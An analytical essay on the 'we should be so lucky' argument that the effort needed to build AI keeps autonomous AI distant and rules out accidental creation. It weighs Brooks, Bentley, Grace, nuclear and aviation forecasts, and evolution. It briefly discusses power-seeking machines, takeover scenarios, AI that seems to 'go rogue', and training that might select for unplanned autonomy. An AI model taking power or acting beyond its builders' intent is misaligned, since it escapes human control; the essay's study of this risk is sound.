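# The "we should be so lucky" argument: does the effort of building artificial minds keep autonomous AI far off?

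## What the argument says and who has made it

The "we should be so lucky" argument is a reply that some engineers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) give to people who fear runaway machines. In their experience, every advance in AI has taken years of skilled work, and the results still fail at things a small child can do. They conclude that a machine acting on its own account is a long way off, and that nobody will build one by accident. A shorter name for this reasoning is the effort argument.

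English speakers say "we should be so lucky" ironically, about something they would welcome but do not expect, such as a rumoured doubling of everyone's pay. An engineer who has spent a month getting a robot arm to pick up a cup might say it on hearing that robots may seize power, because a machine that did anything at all on its own initiative would be a triumph. The argument's name is purely descriptive and has no known coiner, and its main advocates put their case in other words.

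A model, as AI developers use the term, is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters through training, a procedure that adjusts them automatically, over and over, until the model scores well on a body of data or a set of tasks. In reinforcement learning, one form of training, the model tries out actions and the procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a reward, such as points in a game. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Developers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

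An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and set to carry out tasks. Autonomous AI is a system that pursues goals over many steps and chooses its own actions without a human approving each one. Systems can be autonomous to different degrees. An agent left alone for an hour to repair a program is autonomous to a small degree, but most people who call autonomous AI distant are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as able as a person across most intellectual work, or of superintelligence, which would exceed people at nearly all of it. Writers on both sides switch between these meanings, which causes some of their disagreement.

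People who make the effort argument draw two conclusions that they tend not to distinguish. The distance conclusion is that autonomous AI is many years away. The no-accident conclusion is that neither autonomous AI nor unwanted autonomous behaviour will arise unintentionally. A person can accept either conclusion and reject the other, because how long something takes is a separate question from whether anyone intends it. For example, industrial societies warmed the climate through more than a century of hard work, though none of them intended to.

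### The 747 and the garage

One version of the argument compares accidentally building a dangerous robot to accidentally building a jumbo jet. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of objections to worries about AI, quotes a speaker who asks, "Will someone accidentally build a robot that takes over from us?" and likens this to a lone man in a backyard who announces, "I accidentally built a 747". The survey does not name the speaker and cites only a business guide to AI, but the speaker is very probably Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brooks used the same image in a 2002 Salon interview, *Flesh, robots and God*. Asked about a "fiendish genius" who builds a kind of Frankenstein robot, he answered that this was "sort of like somebody building a 747 in his backyard" and that he did not see it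 happening.

In the interview, the genius makes his monster on purpose, while the man in the survey's quotation makes his by mistake. The airliner comparison works well against both stories, because one person cannot supply the labour to build a jet and nobody builds one without noticing. But the point about labour applies only to people working alone, since Boeing did build the 747. The point about noticing depends on engineers designing each part of an aircraft for a purpose they could state. It applies to AI only to the extent that developers know what they are putting into a model, and a procedure that sets parameters automatically is not much like designing a wing.

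Brooks had another reason for confidence, which does not depend on the jet. He told Salon that over the next 20, 30 or 40 years people would build robots incrementally and decide along the way which traits they liked. When they met "uppity robots", they would put controls in. This argument relies on supervision, so it would hold even if robots became cheap and easy to make, provided that builders spot an unwanted trait early and know how to remove it. It would fail for a trait that stayed hidden or that builders wanted for some other reason.

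Brooks was more careful about how far off such machines are than the image suggests. He knew from his own work how hard they are to build. Researchers had spent forty years trying to get machines to do what a two-year-old does, such as telling a cup from a tape dispenser, and he was waiting for "two or three young Einsteins" to work out what was missing. Yet he said it was hard to predict even twenty years ahead. Nobody expects a raccoon to build a robot raccoon, and he likewise doubted whether people were clever enough to build a conscious machine, though he saw no reason in principle why they could not.

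Brooks's later statements emphasize difficulty more. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote him as saying that worry about AI comes from a basic error, in which people see real progress in one part of the field and overlook "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". Brooks (2017) praised a newspaper article for arguing against the "hysteria" that AI threatens humanity's existence. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, part of a four-part essay, he listed seven capabilities that AI of the time could hardly manage, to guide where researchers should put their effort.

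Eray Özkural wrote in a 2017 essay that it is "pseudoscience" to think the singularity can happen in a garage. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that people can no longer keep up. According to Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, Özkural expected technological plateaus and physical bottlenecks to stand in the way. He thought getting past them would take the funds of a very large nation and probably the participation of the whole globe.

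The survey replies that software might turn out to be the scarce ingredient, in which case a private institution could succeed with far less. It adds that nobody knows the minimum effort required. That is fair, but it doesn't support either side, and the survey offers no estimate of its own. The survey is also openly partisan. It sorts objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", and its paraphrases of sceptics need to be read with that in mind. Even if Özkural is right, his claim rules out hobbyists but not a government or a rich company, and it gives no assurance about what such a builder might produce unintentionally.

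Magnus Vinding, a writer on ethics, has extended the idea of effort beyond the people who write the code. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he questions whether human software engineers are the main bottleneck in making better machines. Even if they were, he says, other bottlenecks, such as energy and hardware production, would soon appear if a million times as many agents suddenly set to work on software. Developers would then be back to the task of advancing the entire economy. This answers the objection that machines might one day supply the effort themselves. But it bears mainly on speed, since an economy can grow slowly and still produce things that nobody planned.

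### Bentley's algorithms and Häggström's reply

The computer scientist Peter Bentley gave the argument a more technical form in 2018, in the collection *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?* In Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's account of his reasoning, an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, solves one specific problem, and attempts to improve it bring diminishing returns. Solving the next problem then requires "the hard work of inventing and implementing yet another algorithm". Bentley supported this with the mathematical claim that no algorithm can outperform all others on all problems. In his view, building a machine with a thousand skills takes a thousand rounds of human labour, and the process never begins to run by itself.

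He concluded both that AI can develop only slowly and with difficulty and that it will grow only where people want it to. He predicted that there will be no runaway systems or singularities, and that AI will be just "as intelligent as we encourage (or force) it to be, under duress". He compared AI to crops, cattle and pets, which people have shaped to their own needs.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wrote in the same collection, objected that the claim was too strong. He saw no rational basis for the conviction that nobody will ever discover a general-purpose algorithm. According to the survey's account of the same exchange, some existing algorithms already have an "open-ended problem-solving capacity".

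Häggström's argument is stronger than Bentley's. The "no free lunch" theorem, the mathematical result behind Bentley's claim, concerns performance averaged over every possible problem, and most possible problems have no pattern for any method to exploit. A method could do badly on those and still cope with nearly everything that people care about. The human brain, for example, can learn chess, cookery and contract law. Developments since 2018 also count against Bentley's premise. A single large language model, which developers train on text, can translate, write programs and answer examination questions, and nobody had to invent a separate algorithm for each task. But Häggström shows only that Bentley has not ruled out a general algorithm, not that one is near.

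Häggström also argued that even if superintelligence is many decades away, the work of giving such a system suitable goals may take all of that time, "with little or no room for procrastination". A reader could therefore accept that autonomous AI is far off and still see reason to start that work now.

Bentley urged his readers to put fear aside and "marvel at the persistence and skill" of the specialists who dedicate their lives to AI. Häggström wrote on his blog that Bentley was simply offended that other people talk about risks when he and his colleagues work so hard. Häggström may be right about the motive, but that doesn't refute the argument. Bentley did more to weaken it himself when he said that people are terrible at predicting the future and that even world experts' predictions are almost always completely wrong. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy take this as a reason to prepare for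 superintelligence. It is at least a reason to distrust flat statements that there will never be a runaway machine.

### Who holds which conclusion

Bentley is unusual in stating both conclusions so plainly. Other writers commit themselves to one and leave the second vague, or reject it.

The no-accident conclusion can be defended without a forecast. Loukidelis states it in the title of a 2025 essay, *We Will Not Accidentally Create AGI*. Mario Verdicchio had argued along similar lines in 2018, in a passage that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He wrote that however complex AI systems become, they remain "artefacts built by human beings for very specific purposes". He was answering Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had argued that a machine with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources. Verdicchio allowed that a chess-playing robot might behave like that,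 but someone, such as a malicious programmer, would have to give it the necessary instructions and apparatus. Evidence that machines acquire such behaviour without anyone's instructions would refute this reasoning. Evidence of rapid progress would not, because the reasoning does not depend on when robots become capable enough.

Several authors say that autonomous AI is far off but say little about accidents. The writer Ted Chiang, also quoted in the survey, called a single human-equivalent AI "a long way off" and expected humans to go on driving technological change, using tools they had already invented to invent new ones. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, thought that superhuman intelligence would come through changes across the whole of society, and "changes like that take time". He concluded that it was too early for detailed safety mechanisms, just as nobody could have engineered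 airbags before the idea of cars. The abstract of Metacast's *Strachey Lecture* (2018) argues that researchers have already put in far more labour than Alan Turing once thought sufficient and are "still not close" to human-level intelligence.

On July 25, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Experts disagreed in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), saying that AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. If they are right, people must still supply the progress, which is a version of the argument's premise. According to the article's summary, AI also sometimes appears to "go rogue". That fits poorly with the conclusion that autonomous AI will not arise by accident, although the appearance may have an innocent explanation.

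The two conclusions are logically separate, and some people accept one without the other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims made for AI, accepts a modest form of the distance conclusion but does not think the no-accident conclusion is safe to assume. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he says that superintelligence will most likely not come this decade, but warns that it could be out of human control unless people radically improve their work on AI safety.

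In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Yampolskiy (2021), in an earlier survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, records that the panel expressed overall scepticism about such an explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The passage he quotes gives the panel's verdict but no measurement of effort, so it is better evidence of what AI researchers believed than of whether they were right.

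### Impossibility and the will to power

Two other objections often accompany the effort argument and need separate treatment. The first is that machines can never be intelligent in the full sense. Ragnar Fjelland made a case of this kind in 2020, based on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. Adriana Braga and Robert Logan argued in 2017 that only humans can have curiosity, imagination, wisdom and humour. If they are right, no amount of labour will suffice. Someone who makes the effort argument, by contrast, accepts that labour produces advances, though each takes a great deal of it, and can agree with Brooks that thinking machines are possible in principle. Each success is also slight evidence against the view that the goal is unreachable.

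*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives reasons why a singularity might not be close but, despite its sceptical title, offers no proof that machines cannot think. It opens with two quibbles about the word "singularity". The first is that a mathematical singularity is a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/(1 − t) does when t approaches 1, whereas many believers in a technological singularity predict only exponential growth, which is fast but finite at every date. The second is that any claim of exponential growth in intelligence depends on the scale used to measure it. Neither quibble concerns how much work it would take to build an autonomous machine.

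The other objection concerns motive. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that frightening scenarios project an alpha-male psychology onto machines, and that an intelligent system might just as well solve problems with no desire to dominate anyone. This objection would still be relevant even if autonomous AI took little effort to build and were due next week. The standard reply is that a system can cause harm without that desire. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the example of a heat-seeking missile, which steers towards its target without aggression. Similarly, a system with an ordinary goal might take power because power is useful for reaching that goal.

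The arguments about motive and effort do overlap in one claim, that a machine has wishes of any kind only if an engineer deliberately builds them in. A defender of the no-accident conclusion adds this claim to Pinker's point that intelligence does not bring a wish for power with it. Yampolskiy sorts objections to AI risk under six headings, and he lists "Too Far", "Superintelligence is Impossible" and the claim that drives for self-preservation and control "Have to be Programmed In" as separate entries.

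## Whether the conclusions follow from the effort

Neither Brooks nor Bentley set out the effort argument as a list of premises. That is common among sceptics. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that doubts about AI risk get plenty of space in the press and little rigorous treatment from academics. They restate three popular objections as premises and conclusions, without claiming that any particular person holds every premise. The effort argument is not among their three, but the same method suits it:

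1. Past advances in AI each cost a great deal of human effort.
2. Future advances will each cost as much or more.
3. Many advances still separate present systems from autonomous AI.
4. Humans must supply the effort.
5. Nobody supplies that much effort without intending the result.

The distance conclusion needs premises 1 to 4, though premise 1 matters only as evidence for premise 2. It doesn't need premise 5, since careless builders would be no quicker than careful ones. The no-accident conclusion needs premises 4 and 5, along with the modest claim that the next advances will take real work. It doesn't need premise 3, because if only one advance remained and it took a hundred people two years, they would presumably still know what they were making.

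Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Premise 2 extrapolates from it and could be wrong in either direction. Researchers tend to solve the easy problems first, so later ones take more effort, but a method that took ten years to find may take an afternoon to reuse. Premise 3 depends on the number of steps to autonomous AI, which nobody knows. Premise 4 fails to the extent that AI systems do the research themselves. Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that autonomous AI is far off, because none of them specifies how quickly the effort will be made.

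### From effort to a date

Let E be the remaining effort in researcher-years, N the present number of researchers and g the continuous rate at which that number grows. After s years there are N·e^(gs) researchers at work. Adding up their labour from now until year t gives N(e^(gt) − 1)/g. Setting this equal to E and solving for t gives

t = ln(1 + gE/N)/g

If the number of researchers stays constant, the formula reduces to t = E/N. The table shows the wait in years for a hypothetical field with 100,000 researchers.

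| Remaining effort (researcher-years) | Constant N | g = 0.2 (about 22% a year) | N doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | about 5.5 | about 3 |
| 10 million | 100 | about 15 | about 6 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | about 27 | about 9 |

If the workforce stays constant, ten times the effort takes ten times as long, but if it grows at rate g, each further factor of ten adds at most ln(10)/g years, or about 11.5 years at g = 0.2. Some of the sceptics whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy survey place superintelligence "hundreds, if not thousands, of years away". In the invented field, a sceptic who says a thousand years could be right about how long the work would take the initial workforce and still be wrong about the date by more than nine centuries.

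The growth columns are too favourable to the other side, though. Doubling every year for nine years would turn 100,000 researchers into more than 50 million, which is more than any field could recruit. If the number instead fell by 5% a year, the field would supply only 2 million more researcher-years in total, and a task that needed 10 million would never be finished. The formula also assumes that a thousand people can do in one year what one person does in a thousand, which is false wherever one experiment has to wait for the result of another. N should also include only people working on the steps that matter. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite Erik Larson, who argues that researchers are neglecting the hard work needed for general intelligence in favour of practical applications. Only measuring the growth in researchers and compute can show which column is closest to the truth.

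Those measurements would still leave E unknown, and it may not be a fixed quantity at all. Nobody can measure how much labour it will take to find an idea that nobody has had, such as the missing insight that Brooks was waiting for. Suppose that one discovery remains, that every researcher-year has the same small chance of producing it, and that the average wait is 10 million researcher-years. The chance that it comes within the first million is then roughly 10%. If ten equally hard discoveries have to come one after another, and the average wait for all ten is still 10 million researcher-years, the chance of finishing within the first million falls to about one in nine million. The distance conclusion therefore depends heavily on Premise 3, because an early surprise is far less likely with a long series of separate obstacles than with a single missing idea. But a defender needs some reason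 to believe in the long series, and the effort that past advances took doesn't supply one.

### Intending a system and intending its properties

Premise 5 can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that nobody works for years without intending to build something. That is close to certain, but it leaves open what else the thing will do. A couple who build a house, for example, do not intend the damp in the cellar. The no-accident conclusion needs the stronger reading, that people who put in that much effort intend every important property of what they make. Verdicchio's remark that AI systems are artefacts built for very specific purposes is true if it means only that their builders intend to build something, but it is persuasive only if they also intend every important property of the result.

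Castle Bravo is a fair test of the stronger reading. The United States set off this thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The project had money, a clear purpose and some of the best physicists in the country. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses it as an example of a serious experiment, with known high stakes, that went wrong because of a faulty model. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, a megaton being the energy of a million tons of TNT, but the device yielded 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo the largest U.S. nuclear explosion* gives a narrower prediction of roughly five to six megatons.

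The error concerned the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers counted on to produce tritium for the fusion reaction. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which their model treated as inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, producing more tritium. Ord and colleagues attribute most of the explosion's energy to this neglected reaction.

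Popular accounts overstate the surprise. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history based on official records, describes a radiotelegram that Los Alamos sent eleven days before the test. It gave an upper limit for the yield, about equal to the actual yield, that was "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already told his staff to set aircraft distances by an even larger figure of his own. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved lives.

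Fallout from the test overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the excess yield made the contamination worse but did not cause it. A 7-megaton test later in the same series produced a cloud not much smaller than Bravo's, so Bravo would still have contaminated the inhabited atolls if it had performed as designed. Bravo also stood on a reef, and the blast threw up large particles of coral that fell back quickly. At the midnight briefing before the test, the commanders had specifically considered the neighbouring atoll of Rongelap and judged that no fallout should reach it. The contamination was a second unintended result, and it did not depend on the mistake about lithium.

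Bravo shows that cost, skill and purpose together don't guarantee the intended result, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it may look. The designers wanted a very large explosion and got a larger one, so the surprise was one of degree. The closest parallel in AI would be an agent that its developers built to work alone on one task and that went well beyond it. A program that began to act alone when nobody meant it to would be a different kind of surprise. Ogle's precaution also gives the defender some support, because it shows that people can guard against an outcome they don't expect. But Ogle could draw on a calculated limit, and AI developers have no comparable way to calculate how far a new system might exceed its instructions.

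### Minds that nobody designed

Natural selection started with creatures that had no nervous systems and eventually produced animals that hunt, hide food and plan ahead, though nobody designed or intended them. If premises 4 and 5 rest on a general rule that minds come only from people who set out to make them, the rule is false.

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have used evolution to argue that human-level AI is feasible within this century. Moravec compared the situation to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, divide this reasoning into two arguments. The first is that engineers could repeat evolution on computers by breeding programs and keeping the best. The second, which assumes no particular method, is that if a blind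 process produced intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it before long.

Shulman and Bostrom tested the first argument by estimating the compute it would need. They assumed that 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which gave 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations per second in a very simple model and 1.2 million in an electrically realistic one, and other models lie some powers of ten above or below these. They concluded that a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of such nervous systems in one year. (Their stated inputs put the low end nearer 10³⁴, but the argument fails either way.) The fastest computer of the day performed 10¹⁶. Ordinary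 computers were then taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so a century at that pace would add only about fifteen powers of ten.

*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) identifies a similar obstacle using a different method. It counts the chemistry inside cells as computation and estimates that human evolution took closer to 10⁵⁰ operations in total. A year at Shulman and Bostrom's rates comes to about 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ operations, so the two estimates are compatible.

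Engineers would not have to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Natural selection put much of its power into things like immune defence, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such inefficiencies might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, though they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. They doubt that the savings would be enough. This fits the effort argument fairly well, because evolution needed no human labour but took an enormous amount of trial and error to produce minds.

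The argument that ignores method avoids the problem of compute, but it assumes that evolution's task was not exceedingly hard. The existence of humans does not establish this. Whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how hard the task was lives on a planet where it arose. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and they disagree about how to account for it.

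Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that your room is one of the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers who exist. Everybody is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so you should assign heads a probability of 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at your room number. Seeing the number cancels this advantage, so the odds are even.

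The Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because that view implies vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that it could outweigh contrary evidence of a trillion trillion to one, and that some people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from so little observation. The Self-Sampling Assumption does not settle the question in this way, so anyone using it has to look at facts that the selection effect could not have guaranteed.

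One such fact is that fairly clever animals evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses use tools and have good memories. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from humans. A crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have evolved without any of these animals being clever. But all of them inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have been the lucky step. Also, only the human line has reached human-level intelligence. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) takes this as a sign that nature has few niches for minds like ours, though it also cites the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who considers human-like intelligence a probable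 outcome of evolution.

The timing of human evolution provides other evidence. A step in evolution is "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If a planet completes all its hard steps in time, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over the period, and the time left at the end is about as long as the gap between two of them. Earth probably has a little over a billion habitable years left. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that if there had been seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that completed them would have done so as early as Earth did. The model therefore counts against a long series of hard steps, and it suggests at most one since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Even so, the physicist Brandon Carter, who devised this approach, concluded that the chance of intelligence evolving on any one planet was probably far below 1.

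Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats this conclusion and adds that even familiar arguments for feasibility need careful handling. Evolution is moderate evidence against the claim that an enormous series of obstacles keeps autonomous AI far off, but it doesn't show when such AI will arrive. The selection effect matters less to the claim that minds can't arise by accident, because a single unplanned mind is enough to refute it, even if we can't tell how often such minds arise.

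### Why an unplanned ability would be odd

The defender's best reply is that complicated abilities rarely appear in machines without deliberate work. Developers have spent decades trying to give machines common sense and the ability to stick to a long task, so why would an unwanted property that is just as complicated appear by accident? Accidents usually break things, as when a dropped watch stops, and they don't add new functions, such as showing the tides. The Castle Bravo nuclear test released more energy than expected because of one overlooked reaction, whereas autonomy needs many abilities that work together, such as noticing a setback and finding another way round it. Evolution did produce such abilities without a plan, but only because selection favoured useful behaviour for hundreds of millions of years.

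I find no fault in this as an account of accidents in the ordinary sense.

The argument is weaker if a training procedure rewards a system for finishing tasks and autonomy helps it finish them. Training would then select for autonomy, as natural selection did, even though nobody planned it. Experiments are needed to find out whether training works this way.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the defender more support. She considers the possibility that training will produce goal-directed systems without anyone intending it, but objects that nobody has measured how strongly training pushes in that direction or how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster. A machine could tidy a house by following a huge set of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, without ever looking for new ways to get the house tidy. Grace also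 describes how the world might look if her objection is right. In that world, companies that want systems without goals of their own have no trouble building them, and "training has never produced an agent unexpectedly". She offers this as a possibility rather than a finding, but it is useful because observation can contradict it.

A defender might also say that autonomy will be no accident because companies want it. Grace explains that goal-directed systems are attractive because a customer can give one an objective and leave the planning to it. This defense keeps the no-accident conclusion literally true but removes most of the reassurance it offered. If people are trying to build autonomous AI, only the distance conclusion still suggests that it won't arrive soon, and its builders will not have intended everything it does.

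Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Brooks that developers will correct faults as they appear, because he thinks small failures will come first. In a 2019 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, he pointed to the surge of research on fairness after people noticed that AI systems were unfair. But small failures do not always come first. Bravo was the first shot of its series, and people discovered the error about lithium-7 at full scale.

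### How improbable is improbable enough

Suppose that these replies succeed and that dangerous autonomous AI looks very unlikely to arise by accident. That estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound, and use a standard rule of probability:

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The effort argument is much less exact than a physics calculation. An engineer who is 95% sure of it, and sees a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is wrong, is accepting a risk of at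 least one in 2,000. Those percentages are invented, but the engineer would need remarkable confidence for the risk to be negligible.

This reasoning does not justify every fear. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. To dismiss runaway machines in the same way, a defender of the effort argument would have to show that no plausible route to harm exists, and the labour behind past advances does not show that.

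The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in the cold. NASA's management had said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. For a threat to the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

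Price accepts that there are experts on both sides, and he does not say that an AI catastrophe is likely. He says that those who dismiss the danger carry the heavier burden of proof, because dismissing a real danger would do far more harm than investigating one that turns out not to exist. An engineer who calls runaway machines improbable may well be right, but would still have to show that they are improbable enough to ignore.

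## Past forecasts based on difficulty and how they turned out

On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's attempt to launch an aircraft failed, the *New York Times* printed an editorial headed "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". The writer reasoned that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become an easy flier, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. Mathematicians and mechanics working together continuously might therefore produce a real flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". The Wright brothers flew 69 days later, on 17 December. The title of EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), an article from an association of aviation enthusiasts, gives the error in days for the lower figure.

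The writer was mocking Langley more than forecasting, so the estimate of millions of years is poor evidence of what careful people believed. Wilbur Wright's forecast is better evidence. In a 1908 speech, he confessed that he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Like the engineers who make the effort argument, he knew the difficulty from his own work, and his estimate was too long by a factor of about 25.

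The Wright brothers built their airplane with very little help while running a bicycle shop, which counts against reading Brooks's remark about the 747 as a claim that small teams can't build important machines. But the brothers had been trying to fly for four years and did not succeed by accident.

### Bohr and the factory

The physicist Niels Bohr made a much better estimate. In early 1939, soon after physicists learned that uranium nuclei can split, Bohr worked out that the rare isotope uranium-235 splits most readily. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so anyone who wanted a bomb would have to separate atoms that differ in mass by little more than 1%. Bohr said this could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". SHiPS's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939*, a teaching page on the origins of the bomb project,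 takes the remark from Richard Rhodes's 1986 history. According to an account of Bohr in The New York Review of Books, he did not expect fission to be used as an explosive soon when he left for Denmark that year.

As SHiPS observes, the unlikely prospect largely came true. The United States built plants to separate isotopes at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and reactors at Hanford in Washington State. At its peak in 1944 the Manhattan Project employed around 125,000 people, roughly one American civilian worker in 400, and by the end of the war it had cost about $2 billion. So "one huge factory" was an exaggeration, but it was far closer than a bare "impossible" would have been. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, about six years after the remark.

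Bohr had said "never, unless", so strictly speaking, nothing refuted him. The physicist Edward Teller recalled that Bohr made this point when he reached Los Alamos: he had told them it would take the whole country, and they had used it. Bohr had a good idea of the effort required, but he wrongly assumed the condition would not be met, and he had no idea how fast the workforce would grow. His assumption must have seemed reasonable in 1939. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's Committee on Uranium, was near retirement and felt no urgency, and he arranged $6,000 for graphite to use in tests.

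He also considered only one route. Hanford made plutonium, an element that chemists first identified in 1941 and could separate from uranium by ordinary chemical means. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, so its makers did not have to sort uranium atoms by mass.

A sceptic can fairly reply that the United States paid for the atomic bomb because it was at war and feared that Germany would build one. Most hard problems never attract that much money. If nobody will spend on AI at a comparable scale, autonomous AI might still be far off. But that conclusion would then depend on a prediction about budgets, and an engineer's experience of difficulty gives no special insight into those.

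### Turing's sixty programmers

Alan Turing made the opposite mistake in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would take up about 10⁹ binary digits. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he concluded that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might do the job. Brooks (2018), in *Steps Towards Super Intelligence*, a lecture at Oxford, showed that 60 workers × 50 years × 333 days × 1,000 digits comes to almost exactly 10⁹. Turing also estimated that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* was twice that size, and Brooks found this about right after counting a page of his own copy.

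In another essay Brooks converts Turing's estimate into 3,000 programmer-years, a tiny amount by the standards of modern software. By 2018 researchers had put in far more work than that without reaching human-level intelligence, which makes Turing's forecast the best historical case for the effort argument. Turing was an able thinker and set out his arithmetic, but he was far too optimistic about both the labour and the date.

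Turing's target was lower than human-level intelligence, though. He predicted that after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human. Brooks describes this as a 70% chance of fooling a person, which would be harder to achieve. No program came close to Turing's target by 2000. In January 2023 Brooks wrote that the performance of ChatGPT and similar systems, though inconsistent, "pushes way past the old comparisons". Two years later, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported that interrogators in five-minute conversations took one model for the human 73% of the time when it had been told to adopt a humanlike persona. Turing's date was therefore about 25 years too early.

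Turing's estimate of labour is harder to judge, because nobody did the work the way he assumed. Brooks notes that the weights of a large language model fill more than a terabyte, or about 8 × 10¹² binary digits. Turing's sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits per day, would need about 400,000 years to write that much by hand. Developers set the weights by training, which takes months. A forecaster in 1950 who knew the right size for the program, but assumed that people would write it, could have made an error like the 1903 editorial's.

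Turing recognized that his sixty workers would finish only if none of their work had to be thrown away, and he remarked that a faster method seemed desirable. He proposed a program that simulated a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which people would then educate.

Other early researchers were bolder. In 1955 John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed that ten men study artificial intelligence for two months. They promised a significant advance rather than a finished mind, so Skeptic magazine was a little unfair when it joked half a century later that the project was still going strong. But Brooks recounts that in the 1960s and 1970s McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others thought human-level intelligence was about a decade away.

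The Cyc project was a long test of the hand-written approach. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing down in formal logic what everybody knows, such as that people stay dead after they die. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 350 person-years. Later estimates of the labour actually spent range from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years, and the result was a database of tens of millions of statements. Cyc found some paying customers, but it never became able to learn mainly by reading for itself, as Lenat had hoped it would.

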